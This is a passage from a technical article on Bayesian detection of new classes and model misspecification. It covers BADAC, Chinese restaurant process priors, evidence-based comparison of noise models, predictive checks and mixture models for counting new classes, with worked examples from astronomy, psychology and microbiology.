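| Running time | 1,282 seconds | 40 seconds | 3 seconds |

BADAC did best on the new kinds of curve, but the comparison favoured it. It used the size of the measurement errors, which the other two methods don't, and the noise matched its formula exactly. When the noise no longer matched the formula, BADAC was still the best at ranking new items, but its probabilities for the known classes became less reliable.

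BADAC lost its advantage on the narrow spikes. Its AUROC was only slightly higher than that of local outlier factor, which did better on both the correlation and the researchers' own rank-weighted score. A spike changes only a few points, and the rest of the curve matches the training data well, so the overall likelihood may fall very little. Roberts and colleagues observe that the new items with the highest known-class likelihoods are probably those with the smallest spikes.

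BADAC was also slightly more accurate at separating the two known classes than a random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees (99.0% against 98.7%). Its class probabilities were well calibrated, unlike the random forest's. But Roberts and colleagues measured calibration only for the choice between the two known classes, not for the probability that an object is new.

The method is slow because it compares every test item with every training item, so doubling both datasets quadruples the running time. Roberts and colleagues suggest replacing the examples of each class with a single template. Their simplest version averages the training curves, giving more weight to accurate ones, and uses the standard error of the average as the template's width. That width shrinks as examples are added, and is only 0.0035 for 7,500 readings that each have an error of 0.3. It measures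 how precisely the class average is known, not how much its members differ. The template would therefore make many ordinary members look new unless it also included the natural spread of the class.

### Where the prior for a new class can come from

The prior matters as much as the likelihood. In the example with d = 1.5, a prior of 0.1% for a new class lowers the probability of "new" from 41% to 6%, and a prior of 10% raises it to 88%. The rate at which new classes have appeared so far is a reasonable guide to the prior if future items will arrive in the same way as past ones.

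The standard rule is the Chinese restaurant process. Its name comes from an imaginary restaurant where each arriving customer either joins an occupied table, with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new one. After n items, of which n_k belong to class k, the prior probabilities for the next item are

P(class k) = n_k / (n + α)

P(new class) = α / (n + α)

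The parameter α acts as a count of imaginary past items from classes not yet seen. With α = 2, the probability that the next item belongs to a new class is 2% after 98 items and 0.1% after 1,998.

This rule ignores how many classes have appeared. Four insects of four different species lead to the same prediction as three of one species and one of another, whereas most people would surely expect more surprises in the first case. Navarro and Kemp (2017), in *None of the above*, examine a more general rule with a second parameter, the discount δ, which lies between 0 and 1. After n items from K classes,

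P(class k) = (n_k − δ) / (n + α)

P(new class) = (α + Kδ) / (n + α)

The model subtracts δ from each class's count and reserves it for classes not yet seen, so each new class makes another one more likely.

In their first experiment, Navarro and Kemp asked 200 people to imagine insect traps at 29 sites. For each site, people saw the species of up to six insects and judged the probability that the next would belong to a new species. On average, seeing another insect of a known species lowered their estimate by 9.2 percentage points, and seeing one from a new species raised it by 7.5 points. The Chinese restaurant process can't produce the second effect. With its best-fitting α, it predicts a 46% chance of a new species whether the four insects seen so far are all of different species or three are of one species and the fourth is of another. The general rule, with its own best-fitting values,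 predicts 75% in the first case and 35% in the second.

The second experiment used 12 insects from two to ten species and varied how evenly they were spread across the species. Moving one insect from a common species to a rarer one lowered the judged probability of a new species by 0.9 points. Neither rule can produce this small effect with fixed parameters, because both depend only on the number of items and the number of classes.

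Navarro and Kemp could explain the effect with models that learn the discount from the counts. Suppose a trap holds two insects of species A and one of species B, and that α is zero. The chance that the next insect belongs to B, making the split even, is (1 − δ)/3, which is three times as high when the discount δ is 0.25 as when it is 0.75. The chance that it belongs to A, making the split three to one, is (2 − δ)/3, which is only 1.4 times as high. An even split is therefore stronger evidence for a low discount than an uneven one. After 12 insects from six species, one such model predicts a 23% chance of a new species if each species has two members, and 36% if one has seven and the others have one each. Of the six Bayesian models in the paper, only the two that learn the discount produced all three effects.

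In Navarro and Kemp's last two experiments, people saw the objects themselves and could assign each to a known category or call it new. In the third experiment, they chose "new" for 47% of objects that were fairly similar to a known one and for 71% of less similar ones. Adding members to a distant known category also made people less willing to choose "new", even though the nearest category had not changed. The fourth experiment hid all but one of the earlier objects, leaving only their category labels, and the category counts still affected people's choices. People therefore combine similarity with frequency, as Bayes' rule does when it multiplies a likelihood by a prior. In Navarro and Kemp's models, the likelihood for a new category is nearly flat over the range of objects that fit on the screen, much like BADAC's.

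These experiments show how people judge novelty, and Navarro and Kemp don't claim that any of their models is the correct way to judge it. The main obstacle for a classifier is that people usually pick the training classes first and then collect examples of each. Applied to a million ImageNet photographs with α = 2.3, roughly the value that the psychologist John Anderson used in an early model of human categories, the Chinese restaurant process gives a new class a probability of about two in a million. That figure has little to do with how often users will submit photographs that belong to none of the training classes. A model that learns the discount would also go wrong if the training set had equal numbers in each class, because it would infer from the evenness that few rare classes remain. A log of items in order of arrival, such as species caught in a trap or faults in a machine, is a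 much better basis for the prior.

### Learning the likelihood from the known classes

The known classes can also help predict where a new one might lie. If their means are widely spread, another class could plausibly lie anywhere in that region. *Generative, Fully Bayesian, Gaussian, Openset Pattern Classifier* (Brümmer, 2013) turns this idea into a classifier with an exact formula. It models each class as a Gaussian distribution around its own mean, with the same covariance, Λ⁻¹, for every class. The means follow a Gaussian distribution around zero with covariance Λ⁻¹/r, so a smaller r spreads the classes further apart.

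The formula is easiest to follow for one feature with a known variance of 1 within each class. After averaging over the unknown mean of class k, the prediction for another of its members is

p(x | k) = N(x; m_k, 1 + 1/(r + n_k)), with m_k = (sum of the items in class k) / (r + n_k)

The variance has two parts, the spread within the class and the remaining uncertainty about its mean. A class without examples has n_k = 0, so the same formula gives

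p(x | new) = N(x; 0, 1 + 1/r)

Suppose r = 0.04, which gives the class means a standard deviation of 5, and the prior probability of a new class is 1%. If the only known class has 20 examples that average 4, an item at x = 8 has a 55% probability of being new. If that class has only one example, at 4, the probability is only 6%, because the true mean of the class could well be closer to 8. A detector that treated the average of the examples as the exact mean would give the same probability in both cases.

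In the full version, the covariance within classes is also unknown, and averaging over it replaces the bell curves with multivariate t distributions, which have heavier tails. Only r remains to be set. A user can choose the r that maximises the model evidence, the probability of all the training data given r, for which Brümmer gives a formula. A large r pulls the class means towards zero and fits widely separated classes badly. A very small r spreads the prior over a huge region, so the actual class means get a low density. The same happens in BADAC when its flat range is too wide, but here the training data determine the width.

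Brümmer's model assumes that classes differ from one another in the same directions in which members of a class differ. In photographs, lighting may vary greatly within every class without distinguishing any of them, while a small detail of shape separates two species. The model can't represent this because it uses a single number to relate variation between classes to variation within them. His paper derives the method but doesn't test it on data.

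Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, combine such a likelihood with the Chinese restaurant prior and apply the result to the features of image networks. In their model, the log odds that an item is known are

log [P(known | x) / P(new | x)] = log Σ_k (n_k/n) p(x | k) / p(x | new) − log(α/n)

The last term is the same for every item, so α affects how many items the classifier calls new, but not how it ranks the items or the AUROC.

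They prove that if all classes share one covariance, are far apart and have many examples, the first term nearly matches a popular score called the relative Mahalanobis distance. This score is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class minus the item's distance from the average of all the training data, measured relative to their overall spread. An unusual value in a direction that has little to do with class raises both distances, so much of its effect cancels. Under these conditions, the score can be read as a comparison between the best known class and a new class drawn from the same population of classes.

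Subtracting the second distance can help considerably. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, it raised the AUROC from 59% to 80% for similar foreign images and from 69% to 83% for dissimilar ones. On ImageNet, the gain for similar images was only one point, from 79% to 80%.

Linderman and colleagues then allowed each class its own covariance, since the covariances of ImageNet classes differ by more than chance would explain. This raised the AUROC for similar images from 89.8% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 80.0% to 70.7% on ImageNet. A full covariance matrix for 768 features contains about 295,000 distinct numbers, and a typical ImageNet class has only about a thousand images for estimating them, even though the estimate also uses data from the other classes. A simpler version, which ignores correlations between features within a class but links the features' variances, reached 81.0%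 on ImageNet. But it lowered accuracy on the known classes from 80.4% to 76.5%, and the AUROC for dissimilar images from 92.6% to 90.7%.

In these results, the Bayesian model ranks items about as well as the best distance scores. The accuracy of its probabilities for "new" is untested, because the researchers judged detection only by AUROC, which doesn't depend on α. Testing that accuracy would require a stream of items with a realistic share of new ones, and a prior chosen before anyone looked at the labels.

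## How can one tell a new class from a wrong model?

A Bayesian classifier gives a high probability to "none of the known classes" when an item fits those classes poorly. The item may belong to a new class, or the classifier's model of the known classes may be wrong. For example, if a sensor's errors are three times as large as its manual states, ordinary readings will fall farther from the training data than the classifier's model predicts, and the classifier will label many of them as new.

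A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that outliers, which people generally treat as a fault in the data, could equally result from a model that leaves something out. Collecting more data won't settle which explanation is right, because it reduces the prior's influence but generally doesn't correct a wrong likelihood.

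### BADAC with the wrong noise model

Roberts and colleagues deliberately broke BADAC's assumption that errors are independent and follow a bell curve of known width. They reused the sine waves and parabolas from their main experiment and changed the noise in two ways, but left BADAC's formula unchanged.

In the first test, 80% of the readings on each curve had the stated error and the other 20% had errors five times as large. In the second, the errors on the sine waves were correlated, so readings on the same curve tended to be too high or too low together. The parabolas and the new items kept independent errors. The shared errors added between 0.1 and 0.5 to an independent variance of 0.09, so the total standard deviation at the far end of a sine wave was about 0.77 instead of 0.3.

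| Result | Noise as assumed | A fifth of errors too large | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for new items, BADAC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| AUROC for new items, local outlier factor | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Correlation of flags with truth, BADAC | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy on known classes, BADAC | 99.02% | 97.71% | 68.88% |
| Accuracy on known classes, random forest | 98.66% | 98.14% | 96.72% |

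With correlated noise, BADAC could no longer choose reliably between the two known classes. When a whole sine wave shifts upwards, BADAC treats the shift as many separate errors that all count against the sine class. The parabolas had no such errors, which biased the comparison in their favour. The random forest had no fixed noise model and could learn from the training curves what a shifted sine wave looks like.

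The AUROC for new items barely fell, because it depends only on how the items rank. The wrong noise model lowered the likelihoods of known items, but most new items still had lower likelihoods than the known ones.

The probabilities of "new" fared much worse. Roberts and colleagues found that the known-class likelihoods dropped so far that the flat likelihood for the new class exceeded them even for known items. The earlier example of the first test, with 100-point curves, shows why. The classifier called a curve new when its squared difference from the training curve, divided by the expected variance, averaged more than 4.1. If a fifth of the errors are five times as large as expected, known curves average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 25 = 5.8 instead of 1, so the classifier would call most of them new.

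Roberts and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting the height of the flat likelihood until the 1% of test items with the lowest known-class likelihoods counted as new. They gave the two comparison methods the same 1%, so the comparison was fair. But the fix works only if the share of new items is known and the ranking is still good. It would flag 1% of the known items in a batch with no new ones, and it would miss at least nine-tenths of the new items in a batch where they made up 10%. Fixing the share at 1% also removes the clearest sign that the model is probably wrong, which is the classifier calling most items new.

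### Model evidence and the cost of flexibility

A better remedy is to ask which noise model the data support. The evidence for a model M is the probability it gives to the data D after averaging over its unknown parameters w:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' evidence on the same data. Multiplying it by the models' prior odds gives their odds after seeing the data.

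Suppose a labelled curve has ten readings, all exactly 0.6 too high, and the first noise model assumes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each reading is two standard deviations too high, which lowers its log probability by 2²/2 = 2. Together, the ten readings lower the curve's log probability by 20 nats, where each nat divides the probability by e, about 2.7.

The second noise model adds a shared offset that moves all ten readings together. The offset is unknown and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation τ = 0.5. Averaging over it gives a cost, on the same scale, of

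½ log(1 + nτ²/σ²) + n m² / [2(σ² + nτ²)]

where n = 10 is the number of readings, σ = 0.3 is the independent error, and m = 0.6 is the error common to all ten. The first term is 1.7 and the second is 0.7, for a total of 2.4 nats. The Bayes factor in favour of the second model is e¹⁷·⁶, or about 45 million.

The first term penalizes flexibility. Before any data are used, the model allows offsets with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ten readings narrow this to 0.093, so the penalty is the log of 0.5/0.093, or 1.7. A model that allows many different offsets spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it gives less to each. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, call the ratio of the final width to the initial width the Occam factor, after the principle of preferring simple explanations.

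Changing τ shows how the two costs trade off:

| Standard deviation of the shared offset | Cost of flexibility | Cost of misfit | Total, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors only) | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 15.7 | 15.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 6.3 |

One curve could favour the wrong model by chance, but the evidence adds up over many labelled curves. The second model gains an average of 12.2 nats per curve if the offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5, and loses an average of 1.2 if the errors are independent. After a hundred labelled curves, the right model would therefore be ahead by about 1,220 nats in the first case and 120 in the second. These curves all come from known classes, so the result concerns only the noise.

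The choice of noise model can reverse the conclusion about whether a later item is new. Suppose an unlabelled curve lies 0.8 above its class at all ten readings, and the new class has a prior of 1% and a flat likelihood from −4 to 4 at each reading. The probability that the curve is new is 99.9% with independent errors and about one in 100 billion with the shared offset.

For many models, nobody can compute the integral exactly. A common shortcut is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

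log p(D | M) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) − (k/2) log n

where ŵ is the best-fitting parameter setting, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. In the example, the best-fitting offset removes the misfit entirely, so BIC gives a cost of ½ log 10, or 1.2 nats, for every row of the table with an offset. It can't distinguish a τ of 0.5 from one of 50, because it ignores the prior. Lotfi and colleagues call BIC a crude approximation and note that in practice it tends to favour models that are too flexible.

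### Choosing the noise model first

These calculations suggest first comparing the candidate noise models on labelled items from the known classes, then checking that the best one fits other labelled items, and only then adding a new class and applying the classifier to unlabelled data. The order matters because labelled items can't belong to a new class, so unless some labels are wrong, any misfit must come from the model.

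The abstract of the BADAC paper states that model-selection methods can diagnose model errors. The main text proposes using evidence to choose how much the members of a class vary, and an appendix gives the likelihood for correlated noise, which replaces the variances with covariance matrices. The abstract's claim is plausible, especially for errors as strongly correlated as those Roberts and colleagues used, but the paper reports no experiment in which model selection detected that the noise model was wrong. In both stress tests, they knew what the noise was because they had generated it, and they kept the wrong formula throughout.

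Astronomers face a similar problem when they search real data for planets. A planet makes its star wobble, which produces a regular signal in the star's measured velocity. Activity on the star also disturbs the measurements, and these disturbances are often correlated over time. *Statistical methods for exoplanet detection with radial velocities*, a 2023 review, warns that ignoring this correlation can easily make astronomers overconfident that a supposed planet is real.

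The star GJ 667C is a good example. In *Bayesian analysis of radial velocity data of GJ667C with correlated noise* (2013), a model with independent noise found evidence for at least four signals and perhaps five. On the same data, a model with correlated noise supported no more than three, and the paper concludes that only two planets have good evidence. The extra planets are the equivalent of a new class that exists only because the noise model is wrong. (A wrong noise model can also make a single class look like several.)

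Too much flexibility causes the opposite error. *A Goldilocks principle for modeling radial velocity noise* (2016) compared noise models on artificial data. The independent-noise model recovered real signals best but also produced more false ones. The correlated-noise models treated part of the real signal as noise, and the most flexible of them, a Gaussian process, gave the weakest detections. A classifier with a shared offset has the same problem, because it will readily accept as known a new class that looks like a known one shifted upwards. Roberts and colleagues' proposal for calibration errors has this side effect too, because it adds unknown calibration parameters and flags only the items that fit badly whatever values those parameters take.

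The choice of noise model can also affect how many objects are found, and the number of objects assumed can affect which noise model is chosen. For the star GJ 163, *Up to four planets around the M dwarf GJ 163* (2013) found that the evidence clearly favoured correlated noise when the model included no planets. It still did with two planets, but the second planet's period was 225 days under one noise model and 25.6 days under the other. With three planets, independent noise had the higher evidence. Astronomers can't observe the same star without its planets to learn the noise separately, but a classifier's labelled items make roughly this possible, provided that the noise is the same in use as in training.

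### Limits of comparing models

Comparing evidence ranks only the models that someone has proposed, and the best of them may still be poor. Suppose that, in the stress test where a fifth of the errors were five times too large, the only candidates are a bell curve with the stated error and one 2.4 times as wide, which matches the overall variance. The wider curve's log evidence is higher by about 1.5 nats per reading, or 150 nats over 100 readings. But it predicts that 32% of readings will fall within one stated error of the true value, when 58% do.

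This mistake would make some new items harder to detect. The spikes in BADAC's other experiment were typically 1.5 units high, five times the stated error of 0.3 but only about twice the widened error. A mixture of small and large errors, which is the correct model here, would gain another 0.3 nats per reading and keep most of the sensitivity to spikes. Jewson notes that Bayesians traditionally handle outliers with a heavier-tailed distribution, such as Student's t, although even its tails are sometimes too light.

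Evidence also depends heavily on the prior, as the table of offsets shows. Lotfi and colleagues constructed a case where this leads to the wrong choice. They generated 100 noisy points from a sum of waves with nine frequencies, then compared a model that allowed all nine with one that allowed only three. The log evidence was 53.8 for the smaller model and 28.9 for the larger one, although only the larger one included the true function. The larger model predicted further points better once given about 50, but the smaller one had higher evidence until there were 297.

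The reason becomes clear from another way of writing the evidence:

log p(D | M) = Σ log p(D_i | D₁, …, D_{i−1}, M)

Each term scores how well the model predicts one data point from the earlier ones. A flexible model with a vague prior predicts the first few points very badly, and those terms count as much as the later ones. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the larger model a prior that made weaker waves more likely at higher frequencies, it predicted well from the start. They also propose leaving out the early terms, which gives a score closer to how well the model predicts new data. When the first 84 points were used only for learning, this score strongly favoured the larger model.

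The problem is worse for large networks. Lotfi and colleagues compared 25 image networks and approximated the evidence for each. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with higher evidence were more accurate on new images. As the prior widened, the correlation between evidence and accuracy became increasingly negative, although the prior had little effect on accuracy. They argue that evidence measures how likely the model was, before training, to generate the training data, which is different from how well the trained model predicts new data. The two should differ little for a noise model with two or three parameters and hundreds of labelled curves, but they can differ greatly for a deep network.

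Bayesian comparison can also give one candidate a very high probability when every candidate is wrong. Suppose the data follow N(0,1), and the candidates are N(−1,1) and N(1,1), with equal priors. The candidates are equally wrong, and the comparison is equally likely to favour either. With 100 data points, there is an 82% chance that the odds for one of them will exceed 99 to 1. With 10,000 points, the chance is 98%.

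*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) shows that this behaviour is general when the models are nearly equally wrong, and uses it to explain suspiciously high probabilities for evolutionary trees. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in macroeconomics and neuroscience. Overconfidence can also affect a single item, because a curve with 100 readings is itself a small data set. If neither the known classes nor the flat likelihood describes the curve well, the classifier may still give "new" a probability close to 0 or 1.

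### Checking whether a model fits at all

A predictive check tests a model without comparing it to another model. The user simulates many data sets from the model, computes a statistic for each, such as the share of readings within one stated error, and checks whether the real data's value would be unusual among them. The p-value is the proportion of simulated data sets with a statistic at least as extreme as the real one. In the example above, checking this share would quickly show that the widened bell curve is wrong, because it predicts 32% instead of 58%.

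A prior predictive check simulates data from the model before it has learned from the real data. It can reveal absurd assumptions, including some about the new class. BADAC's flat likelihood, applied separately to each reading, produces curves that jump at random across the whole range from one reading to the next. None of the new items in the experiments looked like that, so the flat likelihood is a convenient fallback but a poor description of new curves.

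A posterior predictive check, which simulates data from the fitted model, is too lenient when it uses the same data the model was fitted to. Suppose a model has an unknown mean with a vague prior, and the statistic is the average of the data. The fitted model will always reproduce the observed average, so the p-value will be close to 0.5 however bad the model is. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2025) list several remedies in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, including repeating the whole procedure on simulated data to learn how the p-values behave, and checking the model on data held out from fitting. Holding out some labelled items is usually easy for a classifier.

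Held-out known items can also be used to check the probability of "new". If the model of the known classes is right and the prior for a new class is π, the average probability of "new" over known items can't exceed π/(1 − π), whatever normalised likelihood the new class has. With a prior of 1%, the limit is 1.01%, so an average of 30% on held-out known items would show that the model of the known classes is wrong. BADAC should have failed this check badly in its stress tests, where the new class scored higher than the known ones even for known items.

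The choice of statistic determines which faults a check can detect. Suppose all ten readings on a curve are 0.3 too high and the stated uncertainty of each is 0.3. The sum of the squared errors, each divided by the variance, is 10, which is the average value under the independent-noise model. The p-value is 0.44, so a check on the total misfit detects no problem. But the average error is 3.2 standard deviations from zero, with a p-value of 0.002, so a check for shared offsets detects a clear one.

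Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024), in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, build a framework around this difference. They add many kinds of distortion to simulated data and train neural networks to detect each one. A localized test looks for one specific distortion, such as an error in a single reading. An aggregated test adds up the localized results, so it can detect many small faults that wouldn't be convincing on their own. They show that when errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and each distortion affects a single reading, the aggregated test is essentially the classical chi-squared test, which sums the squared errors.

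Running many tests raises the risk of a false alarm. With 100 independent tests at the 1% level, the chance that a correct model fails at least one is 63%. Anau Montel and colleagues correct for this by running all the tests on datasets simulated from the model and recording the smallest p-value from each. They then compare the smallest p-value from the real data with those from the simulations. This also works when the tests are correlated.

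Some checks test only the fitting procedure. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* analyzes the evolutionary tree of horseflies. The method recovered the parameters of data simulated from the model, with well-calibrated uncertainty. But a posterior predictive check on the real data showed that the inferred trees differed slightly from those the model predicted, for example in the relative lengths of their branches. Calibration on simulated data can't reveal this mismatch, because the simulated data come from the model itself.

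### Letting a classifier find the misfit

Instead of choosing a statistic, one can train a classifier to tell real data from simulated data. If it succeeds, the model is wrong in some way that the classifier can detect. Thomas and Corander (2019), in *Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers*, turn this into a measurement. Train the classifier on equal numbers of real and simulated items, and let q(x) be its probability that x is simulated. Then

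q(x) / [1 − q(x)] ≈ p_model(x) / p_true(x)

The average log of this ratio over real data is close to zero if the model is right and negative if it is wrong. It estimates how far the model is from the truth, so it doesn't require a rival model as a Bayes factor does.

In one example, the model and the true distribution were both bell curves. With the model's spread tuned to match the data, the p-value for misfit was 0.46. In another, the true distribution was a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Even with the best spread, the p-value was about 3 in a million, so the test correctly rejected the model.

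The result depends on what the classifier can detect. For the second example, Thomas and Corander gave a simple classifier x, x² and log |x| as inputs. Without the log, it would have found no difference, because the bell curve and the Laplace distribution had nearly the same mean and variance. Even with the log, it estimated the total log ratio as −34.9, when the true value was −71.8. A failed test is therefore good evidence that the model is wrong, but a pass may only mean that the classifier was too simple or had too little data.

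Liu and colleagues take another approach, which generates the rival models automatically. Ordinary Bayesian inference is equivalent to finding the distribution Q over parameter settings θ that minimises

−Σ ∫ log p(y_i | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q‖prior)

where y_i is data item i. Their alternative swaps the logarithm and the integral in the first term:

−Σ log ∫ p(y_i | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q‖prior)

The first version favors parameter settings that each predict the data well on their own, while the second favors a mixture of settings that predicts well as a whole. Suppose a model assumes that every curve in a class has the same unknown offset, when in fact each curve has its own. With enough data, the first version settles on a single offset. The second keeps a range of offsets, because the range predicts the curves better than any single value. If the model is right, the two versions should give nearly the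 same predictions once there are enough data, so a lasting difference is a sign that the model is misspecified.

Liu and colleagues judge how large a difference is too large by simulating data sets from the fitted model and repeating the comparison on each. In their simulations, this test detected wrong regression models, and it worked better with more data and fewer parameters. They also tried a larger problem, reconstructing the speed of seismic waves underground from 256 simulated travel times between 16 sensors. The two reconstructions were almost identical when the model had the sensors in the right places, but clearly differed when it had them in the wrong places, and the ordinary one was then overconfident near the sensors. They compared these reconstructions only by eye, because the formal test would have taken too much computing.

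A test like this can show that a model is wrong without showing which part is wrong. Liu and colleagues leave that question for future work, but labelled data can partly answer it. If held-out known items and unlabelled items show the same misfit, the model of the known classes is probably wrong. If only the unlabelled items show it, the cause may be a new class or a background shift.

If none of the candidate models fits the labelled items, one option is tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1 so that the data count for less. Jewson describes this as a way to guard against overconfidence when the model is wrong. With w = 0.1, the ten readings that were 0.6 too high would lower the log-likelihood by 2 nats instead of 20. But tempering would weaken the evidence against the known class just as much if the curve belonged to a new one.

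## How many new classes are there in the flagged data?

Three hundred flagged items may come from one new class, from several, or from a scattering of unrelated faults. A novelty score can't tell these cases apart, because it judges each item separately. To count new classes, researchers usually fit a mixture model to the whole unlabelled batch, with some components for the known classes and others for possible new ones:

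p(x) = τ₁ f(x; θ₁) + … + τ_E f(x; θ_E)

Here τ_g is the share of items from component g, and θ_g stands for its parameters, such as the mean and covariance of a bell curve. The first G components are the known classes, which labelled items help to estimate. The other E − G components have only unlabelled items. For a given E, the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between computing the probability that each item belongs to each component and re-estimating each component from the items, weighted by those probabilities.

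Adding bell curves never worsens the best possible fit, so the user tries several values of E and compares them with a criterion that penalises extra parameters, most often BIC. With one feature, each extra curve adds a mean, a variance and a share. The BIC penalty for these three parameters is 1.5 log n, or about 10 nats for 1,000 items, so BIC favours the extra curve only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than that.

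The likelihood can also grow without limit if a component shrinks onto a single item, and no fixed penalty can prevent this. Cappozzo, Greselin and Murphy (2020), in *Anomaly and Novelty detection for robust semi-supervised learning*, therefore limit how much the components' spreads can differ in any direction. At each step they also leave out a fixed share of the items, choosing the least likely ones, so that outliers and wrong labels don't distort the components.

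### Unclassified objects in the Sloan survey

In *Objective Subclass Determination of Sloan Digital Sky Survey Spectroscopically Unclassified Objects*, Bazell, Miller and SubbaRao used a mixture model to look for new classes in a large astronomical catalogue. The survey's software classifies objects by their spectra, and a person inspects the ones it can't place. Some remain unclassified, often because the spectrum is too noisy or has too few features. Bazell and colleagues took 1,763 of these objects and added 2,000 each of stars, galaxies, quasars and cool "late-type" stars. They described each object by four colours, the differences in brightness between neighbouring wavelength bands.

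They kept the labels of a random 10% of the known objects and hid the rest. Their model treats whether each object has a label as part of the data. A component for a known class produces both labelled and unlabelled objects, with labels missing at random, while a component for a possible new class produces only unlabelled ones. This helps because a cluster of 100 known objects would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance (0.9¹⁰⁰) of containing no labelled ones.

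Bazell and colleagues tried between 5 and 70 components, and BIC was best at 16. Two of the 16 consisted almost entirely of unlabelled objects:

| Cluster | Unclassified | Stars | Late-type stars | Galaxies and quasars | Likely identity, from the spectra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 360 | 250 | 1 | 7 | Mostly hot subdwarfs or white dwarfs |
| Red | 296 | 9 | 19 | 2 | Mostly ordinary stars with noisy spectra |

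Together these clusters contain 37% of the unclassified objects. The others are spread over clusters of known types, including 325 in a cluster made up mainly of quasars.

Neither cluster seems to be a new kind of object. The stars in the red one lacked labels because they were hard to label, which shows what can go wrong when labels are not missing at random. The survey takes spectra of fainter objects when searching for quasars, so stars mistaken for quasars are more likely to have spectra too noisy to classify.

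The blue cluster qualified because the test was lenient. Bazell and colleagues counted a cluster as possibly new if more than 95% of its objects were unlabelled, but they had labelled only a tenth of the known objects. A cluster could therefore pass even if almost half its objects were known. The blue cluster was 42% known objects, so only about 4% of its members should have been labelled.

The number of new clusters was also unstable. Models with 14 and 24 components had almost as good a BIC. In five more runs from different random starts, the 14-component model had one to three possible new classes, and the 24-component model had four to eight. Bazell and Miller had favoured 60 to 70 components in an earlier study of 50,000 objects with six features.

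### Leaving the number of classes open

A Dirichlet process mixture doesn't require a separate fit for each number of classes. It uses the Chinese restaurant rule as a prior on how items group together, so the number of clusters has no upper limit. Given the current grouping of all the other items, the probabilities for item x are

existing cluster k: proportional to n_k × p(x | items in k)

new cluster: proportional to α × p(x)

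where n_k is the number of items in cluster k, and p(x) is the density of x averaged over every cluster the prior allows. Suppose α = 1, cluster A has 30 items and cluster B has 5. If the density at x is 0.01 under A, 0.2 under B and 0.005 for a new cluster, the three weights are 0.3, 1 and 0.005, so x belongs to B with a probability of 77%. If x lies so far away that the first two densities fall to 0.00001 and 0.0001, it has an 86% probability of starting a new cluster.

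A computer goes through the items many times, taking each one out of its cluster and reassigning it at random with these probabilities. The share of passes that end with three clusters estimates the probability that there are three.

*A Two-Stage Bayesian Semiparametric Model for Novelty Detection with Robust Prior Information* (Denti, Cappozzo and Greselin, 2020) uses a Dirichlet process mixture only for the new items. The first stage estimates the mean and covariance of each known class from labelled data. To guard against wrong labels, it uses only the most compact subset of each class, for example 75% of the items. The second stage uses these estimates to set the prior for one bell curve per known class, then fits the unlabelled batch with those curves plus a Dirichlet process mixture for everything else.

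Tests of the method used simulated batches with three known and four new classes, and each item had two features. In one setting, 300 of the 950 items belonged to new classes, the smallest of which had ten items. In another, 150 of the 1,000 items did, and the smallest new class had one item. In half the tests, 12% of the labels in two known classes were wrong.

Those two classes are round clouds centred at (−4, −4) and (4, 4), and one of the new classes lies between them at (0, 0). If 12% of the items labelled as the first class really belong to the second, the estimate of the first class stretches into a long ellipse. The centre of the new class is then only 1.1 standard deviations from the centre of the ellipse. With correct labels, it would be 5.7 standard deviations from the centre of the first class.

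All the methods separated known from new items fairly well when the labels were correct, but the versions without the robust first stage called far too many items new when labels were wrong. The two distorted classes no longer matched anything in the batch, so the Dirichlet process part of the model rebuilt them as new clusters. The items were still grouped correctly, but two of the supposedly new groups were known classes.

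In a test on real data, Denti and colleagues measured the light absorbed by samples of five kinds of meat. They left beef out of the training data and altered four spectra of other meats, for instance by adding noise or a spike. The model classified all 32 beef samples, all four altered spectra and two turkey samples as new, and divided them into two clusters. One cluster contained the beef and one altered spectrum, and the other contained the remaining three altered spectra and the two turkey samples, which were unusual for their class.

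Denti and colleagues treat very small clusters as outliers and larger ones as classes, which correctly gives one new class here. They acknowledge that a very small cluster can also be a new class that is only beginning to appear, such as a species that has just arrived in an ecosystem.

### Classes that appear over time

When items arrive one by one, an early mistake can affect later assignments. If the first specimen of a new bacterium is put into a known class, it distorts that class and makes the next specimen seem to fit it better. Dundar, Akova and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Nonexhaustive Learning for Online Discovery and Modeling of Emerging Classes*, address this by keeping 2,000 alternative assignments of the items seen so far. After each new item, the algorithm gives more weight to the assignments that predicted it well and drops most of the others. The known classes supply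 the prior for what a new class might look like, much as in Brümmer's classifier.

Their data were 2,054 images of laser light scattered by bacterial colonies of 28 types. They removed four types from the training data and compared their method with an earlier one from the same group, and with a classifier that had labels for all 28:

| Missing type | Accuracy with labels | Accuracy, earlier method | Clusters, earlier method | Accuracy, new method | Clusters, new method |
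|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.5% | 60.5% | 2.7 | 75.7% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 82.8% | 5.5 | 90.7% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 100% | 87.6% | 1.7 | 99.5% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 100% | 92.5% | 4.0 | 99.5% | 1.2 |

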